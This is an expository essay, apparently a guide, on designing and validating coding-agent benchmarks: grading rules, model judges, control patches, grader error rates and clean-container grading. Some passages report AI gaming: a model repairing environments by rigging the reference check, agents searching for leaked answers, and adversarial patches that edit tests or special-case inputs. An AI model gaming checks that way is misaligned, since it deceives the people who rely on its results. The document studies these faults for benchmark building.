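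In Vrdoljak and colleagues' experiments, partial credit mattered most for the weaker models. Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would all have scored between 1% and 3.8% under all-or-nothing grading, because they earned full credit on so few runs. With partial credit they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini is clearly ahead, though the other three are still too close to separate. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for current models, and all-or-nothing grading would probably separate the models better on easier ones.

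Partial credit can also make a model look more useful than it is. With partial credit, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.5%, about 70% of Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3%. But Fable earned full credit on 8.6% of its runs, compared with 26.6% for Opus, so a user who needs finished work would get it from Fable about a third as often. It makes sense to publish both the partial-credit score and the full-credit rate, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does.

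Failed blockers capped the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs (7.8%), and failed gates set 80 (2.3%) to zero. Eighteen of those 80 runs, by Gemini and Qwen, would have scored about zero anyway. Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would be the same without these rules, but by their own figures, Grok 4.6 would apparently rise from last place. It would gain 2.9 points and reach 35.1%, just above Qwen at 34.7% and DeepSeek at 33.6%. The three are statistically tied, so the change in order matters little.

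The effect on a single task can be very large. One task concerns how Asynq, a library for running background jobs, should handle cancelled jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranks sixth overall, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as the clearest case of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. A mistaken gate would lower the scores of correct patches just as much, so benchmark authors should reserve gates for conditions that nobody would dispute.

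### What behaviour cannot show

Two patches can both make cache entries expire correctly and so get full marks from a behavioural grader. One might add a few lines to the existing class, while the other copies the same expiry check into three methods, reformats two unrelated files and uses a date library that appears nowhere else in the project. A maintainer would probably accept the first and ask for changes to the second.

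The second patch has problems with readability, scope, duplication and fit with the project, which no behavioural test can reveal. Other faults look like quality problems but are behavioural. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists needless complexity, duplicated logic, fragile assumptions, poor error handling and heavier use of computing resources among the faults that benchmark tests miss. A behavioural test could catch the last three with the right input or a time limit.

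*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes agent-written patches that pass the tests but put new code in the wrong part of the design, or suppress a problem broadly instead of fixing it precisely. In one case, the agent checked `isStream()` before processing a value, which was reasonable in itself but broke the intended structure of the project's resolver chain. Such faults matter most when somebody has to build on the code later, which a benchmark with one request per task doesn't test.

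### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much this matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the patches had already passed SWE-bench's tests.

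The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or asked for changes, as they would with a real pull request. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patches. It also removed stray debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

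On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below SWE-bench's. Without the adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the gap is 35 points. Even with the adjustment, METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. METR also used the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough, because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

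Messy code explains only part of the gap. The maintainers rejected some patches for verbosity or for ignoring the project's standards, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. Better behavioural tests could catch the last two faults, so METR's figure combines the effects of weak tests and poor code quality.

Several things make the size of the gap uncertain. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and newer models may do better. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed SWE-bench's tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one. But it hadn't chosen the issues at random, and later audits of SWE-bench Verified found many unfair tests. Allowing for unfair tests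 would raise the maintainers' scores. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches.

METR also found that the gap varied a lot between projects, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether its larger gap came from higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode tries to build a maintainer's review into the grader. Lu and colleagues had maintainers write the criteria for tasks in their own projects. Besides testing behaviour and regressions, a grader can include four other kinds of check:

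- **Build and style.** The project's own build and formatting commands must succeed.
- **The agent's tests.** The grader runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original, broken code, where they must fail.
- **Scope.** The author can limit which files a patch changes and how many lines it adds. A language model can check finer limits, such as whether a change stays inside one function.
- **Code quality.** A language model reads the patch and scores it against a written criterion.

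Running the agent's tests on the broken code takes little effort and catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but a test that fails on the broken code isn't necessarily good. For the cache, a test that calls `cache.set("a", 1, ttl=30)` and checks nothing afterwards fails only because the broken code doesn't yet accept `ttl`.

FrontierCode penalises a failed blocker more harshly than ExpertCrowd-SWE does. Any patch that fails one scores zero, including the cache patch that earned 0.6 above. A patch that clears every blocker earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets, including the optional ones. Cognition also reports the share of patches that clear all the blockers, which is an ordinary pass rate. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that using blockers this way is more honest than making a benchmark harder with bigger patches, because some flaws are disqualifying.

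In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The next version averages five runs per task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it also gives a zero to any run that the graders flag for unfair internet use, such as looking up a solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects, 43% more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a request reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test can check this behaviour, so lower scores on version 2.0 are not simply a sign of worse style.

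Cognition has an interest in these results because it enters its own model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third place to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compares. These scores show no sign that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks. Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell about as far, and SWE-2's lead over it barely changed, from 5.8 points to 6.2. However, outsiders can't inspect the tasks to make sure.

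### Senior SWE-bench

Snorkel AI reports behaviour and quality separately in Senior SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real pull requests in 12 projects. The basic solve rate is the share of runs that pass the behavioural checks. For new features, these checks include tests that a language model, following an expert's instructions, writes to fit each agent's solution. The "tasteful" solve rate counts only the runs that also pass four quality checks: a rubric for the task, a check for bloat, a check that the patch follows the project's practices, and a comparison with an expert's solution.

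These are the scores of the models that appear in both benchmarks' current tables:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Senior SWE-bench, basic | Senior SWE-bench, tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 56.4% | 27.7% |
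| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44.0% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |

These six models rank in nearly the same order on FrontierCode 2.0, the tasteful solve rate and the basic solve rate. The similarity between the first two rankings doesn't show that the benchmarks agree about quality, because better models may simply be better at everything.

The two solve rates sometimes diverge. Gemini 4 Argon solves 56.4% of the tasks by the basic measure and GPT-5.6 Terra solves 36.8%, but their tasteful solve rates are nearly equal, at 27.7% and 27.4%. About half of Gemini's working solutions fail a quality check, compared with about a quarter of Terra's, and a single combined score would hide this difference.

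### Language models as judges

The main argument for using language models as judges is that few other automated methods can assess whether code is readable or fits a project. Maintainers could do it, but they would have to review every patch from every new model. A judge model can apply the same written criterion to thousands of patches, including solutions the criterion's author never imagined. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably and use model judges for softer qualities, such as whether code is idiomatic.

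Vrdoljak and colleagues are more wary of model judges, citing bias and unreliability. In their benchmark, ExpertCrowd-SWE, ten of the 100 tasks have a criterion judged by a model, with an average weight of 8.5% in those tasks. These criteria make up 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight, so a judge that was wrong every time could hardly change a model's score by more than a point. Their small weight also means that the benchmark measures very little of what only a judge can assess.

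Judges have much more influence in Senior SWE-bench, where a working solution counts as unsolved if it fails a quality check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both score each patch, and the benchmark averages their scores. Snorkel AI set a low pass mark, anything above 2 out of 5, and calibrated it against human reviewers. Even so, more than a third of Claude Opus 5.5's working solutions fail at least one of the four quality checks.

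The two judges are made by Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models take the top nine places for tasteful solutions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes tenth, although it would be fifth by the basic solve rate. The judges may favour code that resembles their own, or Gemini may write code that fits these projects less well. The second explanation is quite possible, because METR's human reviewers also found differences in quality between companies' models. Maintainers could help settle the question by reviewing a sample of the same patches without knowing which model wrote them.

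Comparing each patch with an expert's solution can also bring back the reference matching that behavioural tests are meant to avoid. For example, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes a baseline prompt that has a model rate a patch from 1 to 5 against the reference patch. A patch that correctly solves the core problem may get 4 because its approach or style differs slightly. Snorkel AI's low pass mark should protect most patches that differ only in this way, but a judge that sees the expert's design may still rate a good alternative as poor.

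Some quality checks don't need a judge. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) pairs hidden behavioural tests with structural probes, which check how the agent organised the code. Such checks produce the same result every time, but they can still be unfair, as when a limit of 200 added lines rejects a good solution that adds 210.

### Whose idea of quality

People disagree much more about what makes code good than about whether it behaves correctly, for example whether a cache should still hold an expired entry. Lu and colleagues admit that designing a rubric is subjective, since the maintainer decides what to include, what to make a blocker and how to weight the rest. If one person makes those decisions, the benchmark may reward agents for guessing that person's preferences, much as an inherited test rewards them for guessing a function's name. In METR's baseline, maintainers turned down about a third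 of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, which suggests that the problem is serious. A rubric written by one maintainer would presumably fail some good work too.

Cognition would presumably reply that contributors have to satisfy maintainers' preferences. That is true for someone who wants to get a patch into a particular project, and FrontierCode's scores are informative about how well an agent would do at that. They are less informative for a company with different conventions.

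An author can make quality criteria fairer by tracing each one, as with behavioural assertions, to the request, the project's written guidelines or a consistent pattern in its code. FrontierCode gives agents guidelines on tests, formatting and style. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, however, none of the published guidelines requires the agent to send every line of a long message through the new function, yet a patch that doesn't scores zero. Other maintainers might well have merged such a patch. Until several reviewers agree on such criteria, a benchmark of behaviour should report them separately, as Senior SWE-bench does, and keep them out of its main score.

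## Checking the grader before release

A grader is a program, so its author can test it by giving it patches whose correct verdict is already known. These are control patches. The checks run from the cheapest to the most laborious:

1. The reference solution must pass.
2. The unchanged code must fail, and so must a patch that only adds a comment.
3. Grading the same patch again must give the same verdict.
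4. Valid solutions with different designs must pass.
5. Incomplete and deliberately wrong solutions must fail.

The first check is whether the grader accepts the reference solution. A grader that rejects everything, perhaps because a library is missing, also rejects every bad patch, so testing it only on bad patches would not reveal the fault.

Vrdoljak and colleagues build the first two checks into ExpertCrowd-SWE's container images. An image builds only if the reference solution earns full credit on every criterion and both the unchanged code and the comment-only patch earn no credit on any. A test that checks whether old behaviour survives already passes on the unchanged code, so it can't earn credit by itself under this rule. The test's author has to make it a gate or combine it with a test of something new.

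The comment-only patch is useful alongside the empty one because some harnesses, including SWE-bench's, set empty patches aside without testing them. A patch that adds a comment goes through the whole procedure. It also exposes a criterion that only checks whether a file has changed.

### When the reference solution fails

Anyone can run a published benchmark's reference solutions through their graders as a first check. DeepSWE came out on 26 May 2026, and by 31 May Kim had done this for all 113 of its reference solutions (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). The run took less than an hour on one rented machine and cost less than a dollar.

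At first, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim thought the tasks were unlikely to have all broken independently, so looked for a shared cause. The grading framework starts its containers with Docker Compose, an add-on that the rented machine lacked, so every task stopped with an error before reaching its grader. After Kim installed Docker Compose, all but four of the solutions passed.

Those four tasks, for the projects LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub, failed again when Kim ran each one alone, so interference between tasks running at the same time did not cause the failures. Kim did not determine the cause. The tasks may be broken, their tests may give inconsistent results, or the environment may have changed since the DeepSWE images were built.

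LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* describes a June 2026 version with the same tasks and a revised grading set-up, which tests patches in a clean environment. This change could have fixed the four tasks if the old set-up caused their failures, but neither LLM Reference nor Epoch AI reports whether the four reference solutions now pass. Even if no patch could pass those tasks, they would lower an agent's score by at most 3.5 points.

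A reference solution can also pass because somebody has rigged the check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe a benchmark that gives agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. Of its 397 candidate environments, 225 passed the reference check immediately. They let GPT-5.6 Sol repair the other 172 by editing only the file that builds each environment, and 167 of them then passed.

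Cuadron and Gupta audited the repairs and found that some had manipulated the check. One trick made tests that passed on the old code report a failure, so that they would look like proper evaluation tests. Another gave the reference patch special treatment when the grader applied it. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 environments that the audit flagged and moved the check into a separate container, out of reach of what it was checking.

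Running the reference solution through the grader tests only one route to a solution. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that reference solutions don't always take the routes that agents find and can hide basic faults in the environment. If the reference solution never needs a certain tool, nobody notices that the tool is missing until an agent tries to use it.

### Grading the same patch again

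Repeating a test a few times exposes only the least reliable tests. If a test wrongly fails one time in ten, five runs in a row will all pass 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running a reference solution that many times may be feasible overnight, but it is better to remove the usual causes of unreliable results beforehand, such as network access and random inputs.

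Cuadron and Gupta drop a task if the reference solution fails and then passes on a second try, because they take the second result as proof that the task is inconsistent. They lost four chains this way. Retrying until the reference solution passes would hide the problem from the benchmark's makers, but the inconsistency would still affect the agents being tested.

### Control patches for the expiring cache

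ExpertCrowd-SWE has three kinds of control patch beyond the basic checks:

| Kind | Required verdict | Tasks, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative valid solution | Pass | 35 |
| Adversarial patch, which might edit the tests, special-case their inputs or disable the feature | Fail | 30 |
| Lazy or do-nothing patch | Low score | 42 |

Many tasks have more than one kind. Slightly more than half have none, and for those Vrdoljak and colleagues rely on the two basic checks, a senior engineer's review and trial runs.

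The expiring cache already has three good control patches, namely the designs that delete on read, sweep in the background or use a priority queue. The author now needs bad ones. A useful method is to take the reference solution and break one requirement at a time:

| Control patch | Correct verdict | Verdict from the tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Three alternative designs | Pass | Pass |
| Adds a comment | Fail | Fail |
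| Accepts `ttl` and ignores it | Fail | Fail |
| `get` respects the lifetime, but `len` counts everything | Fail | Fail |
| Storing a key again keeps the old lifetime | Fail | Fail |
| Never stores an entry with a `ttl` below 10, and never expires the others | Fail | Pass |
| Forgets to add the current time to `ttl` | Fail | Depends on the machine |

The last two patches reveal a gap in the tests. No honest developer would write the first, but it shows that the tests never check whether the same entry is present at first and gone later. They check that a one-second entry has disappeared and that a ten-minute entry is still there, so a patch can pass both checks by treating short and long lifetimes differently.

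The other patch contains an ordinary mistake:

```python
self._expires[key] = ttl    # should be time.monotonic() + ttl
```

On Linux, `time.monotonic()` normally counts the seconds since the machine started. Five minutes after startup, the clock reads 300, so the one-second entry counts as expired, the ten-minute entry doesn't, and the patch passes. After an hour, the clock reads 3,600, so both entries count as expired and the same patch fails. Grading it five times in quick succession would probably not reveal the inconsistency, so some of the repeats should use different machines.

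One more test catches both patches:

```python
def test_entry_lives_then_expires():
    cache = Cache()
    cache.set("a", 1, ttl=5)
    assert cache.get("a") == 1
    time.sleep(7)
    assert cache.get("a") is None
```

The margins again allow for slow machines and the background sweep. The author should then rerun all the control patches, because a new assertion can also reject a good solution.

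A change meant to break the reference solution doesn't always make it wrong. In *Veritas* (2026), the official tests for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, accepted 44 of 133 altered reference solutions. Of those 44, 34 were valid. Fifteen behaved exactly like the original, and manual review found that another 19 still met every requirement. Only the other ten exposed weak tests. Tightening the tests until all 133 failed would have made them reject correct solutions.

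### Trials with several agents

Authors can write control patches only for designs they have thought of. Trial runs by agents supply other designs, especially when the agents use models from different companies. Models from one company probably share much of their training data and many tendencies, so eight attempts by one of them may all use the same design.

A second company's model may solve requests that the first model never solved. In BOBA's trials, Claude Opus 4.8 made eight attempts at each of 14,921 candidate requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol then made eight attempts at each one that Claude had never solved. GPT solved 816 of them, or about one in seven of those with complete results. Without GPT's attempts, a reviewer might have suspected that those 816 were impossible. Extra models don't always add that much. When Cuadron and Gupta later ran ten models on the finished benchmark, they all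 tended to fail on the same chains.

The reviewer can start with the failures, finding the assertion that failed in each and deciding whether a correct program could also fail it. If a trial patch for the cache fails because `len` counts an expired entry, the patch is wrong, since the request says `len` must exclude expired entries. If the request had not mentioned `len`, the same failure would suggest a fault in the request or the test.

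The reviewer should also read the passing runs, use the changed software as the user would, and look for requirements that the patch skipped. Beam's developers had a model inspect successful runs for cheating and for environment faults, such as missing tools, that might have kept the agent from the intended solution. A surprising pass needs extra scrutiny because the model may have memorised a detail that the request omits, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`.

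Four parts of a task can be at fault, and the pattern of results often suggests which:

| Pattern | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated tasks fail, including their reference solutions | Environment | Look for something they share, as Kim did |
| Different agents fail the same assertion, and the reference solution passes | Request or test | Trace the assertion to the request or the existing code |
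| The reference solution passes but does something the request forbids | Reference solution and test | Correct both, working from the request |
| One patch gets different verdicts | Test or environment | Look for timing, network access or random inputs |
| A patch passes but fails in ordinary use | Test | Add an assertion and rerun the control patches |

Changing the starting code can also isolate a fault in a test. In 14 of BOBA's chains, a model failed a test when building on its own earlier work but passed the same test when building on the developers' code. The test evidently depended on how the developers had implemented an earlier request. Cuadron and Gupta removed all 14 chains, but discovered the fault only after evaluating the models.

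### Separate authors for the tests and the reference solution

If one person writes both the tests and the reference solution, the same misunderstanding can get into both, and the reference solution will still pass. Feng and colleagues guard against this in FeatureLoop, their October 2026 benchmark of requests that grow in stages. One agent writes the tests and another writes the reference solution, both from the same specification. Neither can see the other's files or results, and by default they use models from different families.

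The reference solution has a working version for each stage. The tests for a new requirement must fail on the previous stage's version and pass on the new version and every later one. Some tasks also have valid alternatives and deliberately faulty versions as control patches.

When a reference solution fails a test, reviewers decide where the fault lies before anyone edits anything:

- If the test is wrong, only the tests change.
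- If the reference solution is wrong, its author rebuilds that stage and all the later ones.
- If the requirement is ambiguous, the specification gets a new version, and everything that depends on it has to be redone.
- If the environment is wrong, somebody repairs it before running the checks again.

This prevents the easiest repair, changing the test until the reference solution passes. The method can't catch every error, because two models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

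Construction and a first human review produced 123 working candidate tasks. Tencent's Hy3, two DeepSeek models and GLM 5.3 then attempted every task. Human reviewers read the conversations, edits and test results, sent defective tasks back for repair, and repeated the affected checks and trials. The final benchmark has 61 tasks.

### Tasks that no model solves

If every trial model fails a task, the task is either very hard or broken, and the score alone doesn't show which. In BOBA's trials, Claude and GPT both failed the same 5,145 of the 14,921 candidate requests (34.5%). To check whether these requests were faulty, Cuadron and Gupta had two models look for behaviour that the hidden tests required but the request omitted.

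The models found such gaps in 294 requests that were still candidates for the benchmark. After these were rewritten, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75 in new trials, while technical failures cut short the trials of the other 219. Unsolved requests with no apparent gap stayed in as "hard but fair" because the developers' own patches passed the tests.

A fifth of the finished benchmark's requests had each gone unsolved in 16 trial attempts. The ten ranked models passed these requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the others. The gap may be so small partly because a later review rewrote about 23% of the benchmark's requests. Still, the result suggests that discarding every unsolved request would have removed many sound ones.

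In that review, models from three families read each request beside its tests, without seeing the developers' patch. All three had to accept the same text. They differed in strictness. In the first round, GPT-5.6 judged 21.5% of the requests insufficient, compared with 12.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 10.6% for GLM-5.2. Requiring agreement makes the result depend less on one model's standards. But the models that wrote the requests had also seen the tests, and people have not yet checked a sample of the verdicts, though Cuadron and Gupta plan a human review of 80 requests.

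A person can also check whether a task is solvable by doing it. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, a person used the tools to complete selected tasks that every model had failed in all its trials. This is stronger evidence that a task is solvable than a reference solution, because the person has to work from the request.

Partial credit can hide an impossible task. On the hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, an export feature for the CirC compiler, all seven models score between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be sound, but when such different models get almost the same tiny score, a reviewer should check whether a single obstacle, such as a required name missing from the request, stops them all.

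### Bias from the trial models

Trial runs can bias a benchmark if its makers use the results to choose tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken, meaning that no correct solution could pass their tests, and a trial model solves 60% of the other 950. The model fails all 50 broken tasks and 380 of the sound ones. If the makers keep only these 430 tasks to get a hard benchmark, 11.6% of it is broken, more than twice the original 5%.

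Selecting tasks that a particular model failed can also distort the ranking. Two equally good models might each solve half of the candidate tasks, but not the same half. If the makers keep only the tasks that the first model failed, that model will score close to zero, while the second may still score about 50%.

Repairing tests after trial runs tends to bias the ranking in favour of the models used in those trials. Reviewers loosen a test when they see it reject a trial model's valid design. A model that wasn't in the trials may use a different valid design that the test still rejects, because no trial exposed the problem.

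Both benchmarks with large trials ranked models that had helped to build them. FeatureLoop's 12 ranked models include all four of its trial models and two more from the pool that wrote and reviewed its tasks. There is no obvious sign that this helped the trial models. With both kinds of feedback, Hy3 comes last at 36.1%, and the other three trial models score between 60.7% and 70.5%, compared with 72.1% for the best model. However, nobody knows what the trial models would have scored on tasks built without them.

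Cuadron and Gupta tested for this kind of bias by comparing each model's results on rewritten and unchanged requests, then checking whether models from the reviewers' families gained more from the rewriting than other models did. The difference was −1.0 percentage points in one version of the experiment and +0.8 in another, so any advantage was very small.

The simplest protection is to run the trials with models that won't appear in the ranking, such as the previous generation. Vrdoljak and colleagues partly do this. Their task writers test each task on Claude Opus 5, which is not in the ranking, though its successor is. However, they also chose the final 100 tasks for difficulty against current frontier models, which probably raised the share of tasks with unfair graders. Benchmark makers who select for difficulty should therefore check the hardest tasks most carefully.

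### How reliable model auditors are

Careful human review can miss many defects. Each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task received an average of three hours of human review, and an adversarial agent tried to cheat on every one, according to *Every Benchmark Is Broken*. Even so, *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

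Language models can help to find such defects, but estimates of how many they find depend heavily on how detection is scored. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which uses defects that benchmark makers acknowledged when they released corrected versions. The auditor is given only the original task and must identify the acknowledged defect. An auditor based on GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of them. Crediting an auditor for flagging a faulty task regardless of its reason overstates detection by up to 54 percentage points, and a wrong reason is of little use to whoever has to repair the task.

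Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, report somewhat better results for their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit. It gives an agent the request, tests and environment, and optionally the records of earlier runs. The agent has to support each finding with evidence from the files. They compared its findings with three lists of known issues:

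| Benchmark | Known issues | Found exactly | Found at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 67% | 81% |
| BixBench (biology) | 24 | 63% | 79% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 12 | 83% | 92% |

The Terminal-Bench list is the most convincing, because the maintainers had compiled it for their own repairs without seeing the tool's findings. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that another tool, BenchGuard, exactly matched 83.3% of the issues experts had found in a 50-task subset of BixBench. A single model seems unable to match that many alone, since Wang and colleagues give 54.2% for BenchGuard's best single-model setting.

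False alarms are less of a problem than missed faults. Human reviewers checked a sample of 56 serious issues reported by Auto Benchmark Audit and confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tool could also read agents' runs, they fully confirmed 92% of 25 issues. The two-model review by Aggarwal and Hu did well at both finding faults and avoiding false alarms, but it looked for only one kind of fault and its test cases were clear.

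Run records let an auditor find problems that reading alone can't reveal, such as an environment that has changed over time. Auto Benchmark Audit found serious issues in more tasks when it used run records. Reading the task alone had flagged only about half of those issues as serious. But runs can also mislead a model. In Task Verification Bench, once GPT-5.4 could run the harness, it tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake.

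The kind of evidence a reviewer sees also matters outside coding. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two model judges reviewed verdicts on agents that operate a computer. Without the screenshots, each judge changed at least 12 of its decisions, and one detected 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14.

Models are much worse at deciding whether a particular patch is correct. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to accept or reject finished code, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. An auditor's claim that a grader misjudged a patch should therefore include an input that demonstrates the error, so that a person can run the code and check the result.

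Statistics can help decide which tasks to inspect first. Stanford AI Lab describes a method that looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers, such as weak models passing a task that strong ones fail. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that the method ranked as most suspicious were flawed. The method needs results from many models, so it suits a published benchmark better than a new one.

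A model auditor is worth using as a first pass on a new benchmark, but the author can't assume that unflagged tasks are sound. If 20 of 100 tasks have defects and the auditor finds half of them, repairing the ones it found still leaves 10 faulty tasks.

### What the remaining errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of an agent's patches that are truly correct. The grader wrongly rejects a share *b* of the correct patches and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the incorrect ones. Correct patches then contribute *p*(1 − *b*) to the reported score, and incorrect ones contribute (1 − *p*)*a*:

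observed score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*)

Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect patches and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones:

| True score | From correct patches | From incorrect patches | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% | 1.5% | 57.5% |

Both agents score lower than they should, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. As the second form of the equation shows, the grader's errors multiply every difference between agents by 1 − *a* − *b*, which here is 0.75. A perfect agent would score 80%, so a benchmark can seem to leave room for improvement when the only remaining failures are correct solutions that the grader rejected.

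The order of the agents stays the same only if both error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose the weaker agent has memorized names from the original project, so the grader rejects just 5% of its correct patches. Its observed score becomes 57% + 2% = 59%, and it overtakes the agent that is truly ten points better.

To estimate *a* and *b*, reviewers can judge a random sample of graded patches by hand. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 50 of its patches pass. The reviewers find that two of the passing patches are wrong and 12 of the failing ones are correct, so the agent really solved 48 + 12 = 60 tasks. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of incorrect patches that passed, which is 2 out of 40, or 5%. The false rejection rate, *b*, is the share of correct patches that failed, which is 12 out of 60, or 20%. The denominators are the numbers of incorrect and correct patches,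 not the 50 that passed or the 50 that failed.

If the reviewers find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. With an error rate *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 90 checks, this chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3.3%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true error rate could still be about 3%. If 45 of the patches were correct and 45 incorrect, the error rate for each group is based on only 45 checks and could be as high as 6.4%.

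Checks that share a task provide less information than independent checks, because one bad assertion can misjudge several patches at once. Suppose the 90 checks are three patches for each of 30 tasks. If the three verdicts on a task were always right or wrong together, the 90 checks would count as only 30, and the error rate could be as high as 9.5%. In practice, the limit will be between 3.3%, the figure for 90 independent checks, and 9.5%.

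Control patches that the author used to repair the grader don't count towards this estimate, because the author kept changing the grader until it classified them correctly. The estimate needs fresh patches, preferably from agents that took no part in the trials. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan a similar audit for ExpertCrowd-SWE. An independent judge will review a sample of agents' runs, and they will publish how often the judge disagrees with the graders.

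## Grading the patch in a clean container

The same patch can get different verdicts depending on where the grader runs. The simplest option is to run the grader in the container where the agent worked. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks in containers, does this by default, as the diagram in its *Overview* shows. But an agent that has worked for an hour leaves a lot in the container besides the patch, and this can change the verdict.

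Suppose an agent working on the expiring cache installs `sortedcontainers`, a Python library that keeps items in order, without adding it to the project's dependencies. The tests pass in the agent's container, but the cache crashes for anyone who installs it elsewhere. Leftover processes can also make the test results wrong. An agent may start a web server to try an early version of its code and leave it running. The finished version then can't start on the same port, so the tests run against the old one. An agent might also edit an existing test while renaming a function, or set an environment variable that its code needs.

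These are all honest mistakes, but agents have also looked for leaked answers. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model tested attempted this on hard problems.

Undeclared dependencies are fairly common. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 13% of agent-written projects had dependency lists that were missing one to three packages, although some of those packages were still installed as dependencies of listed ones. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) ran 1,000 projects by three agents in clean environments and traced which packages each program loaded. They found incomplete lists that functional tests did not detect. In both studies, the agents wrote new projects. The rate is probably lower for patches, because an existing project already lists most of its dependencies.

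Clean-container grading takes only the patch from the agent's container and tests it in a fresh copy of the environment.

### Building the environment

A Docker image is a stored snapshot of installed software, and a Dockerfile is the list of commands that builds it. A benchmark author should keep the image as well as the Dockerfile, because the same commands may build something different next month. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) reports that outside changes, such as updated libraries, are the most commonly documented cause of failed or altered builds. Old base images can also disappear from public registries.

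Pinning means specifying the exact version of everything in the image. A digest, a fingerprint computed from an image's contents, always identifies the same image. A label such as `python:3.12` isn't enough, because its publisher can attach it to a newer image.

For an old base commit, the author also has to work out which package versions were current at the time. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) filters Python's package index to hide anything released after a chosen date, so the ordinary installer picks the versions it would have picked then. *BeyondSWE* (2026) uses an agent that starts from a bare Ubuntu container and installs missing software until the project's existing tests run. The successful commands become the Dockerfile. *HerAgent* (2026) attributes most of the failed set-ups it analysed to package problems, with 45.6% due to missing dependencies and another 17.5% to conflicts between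 them.

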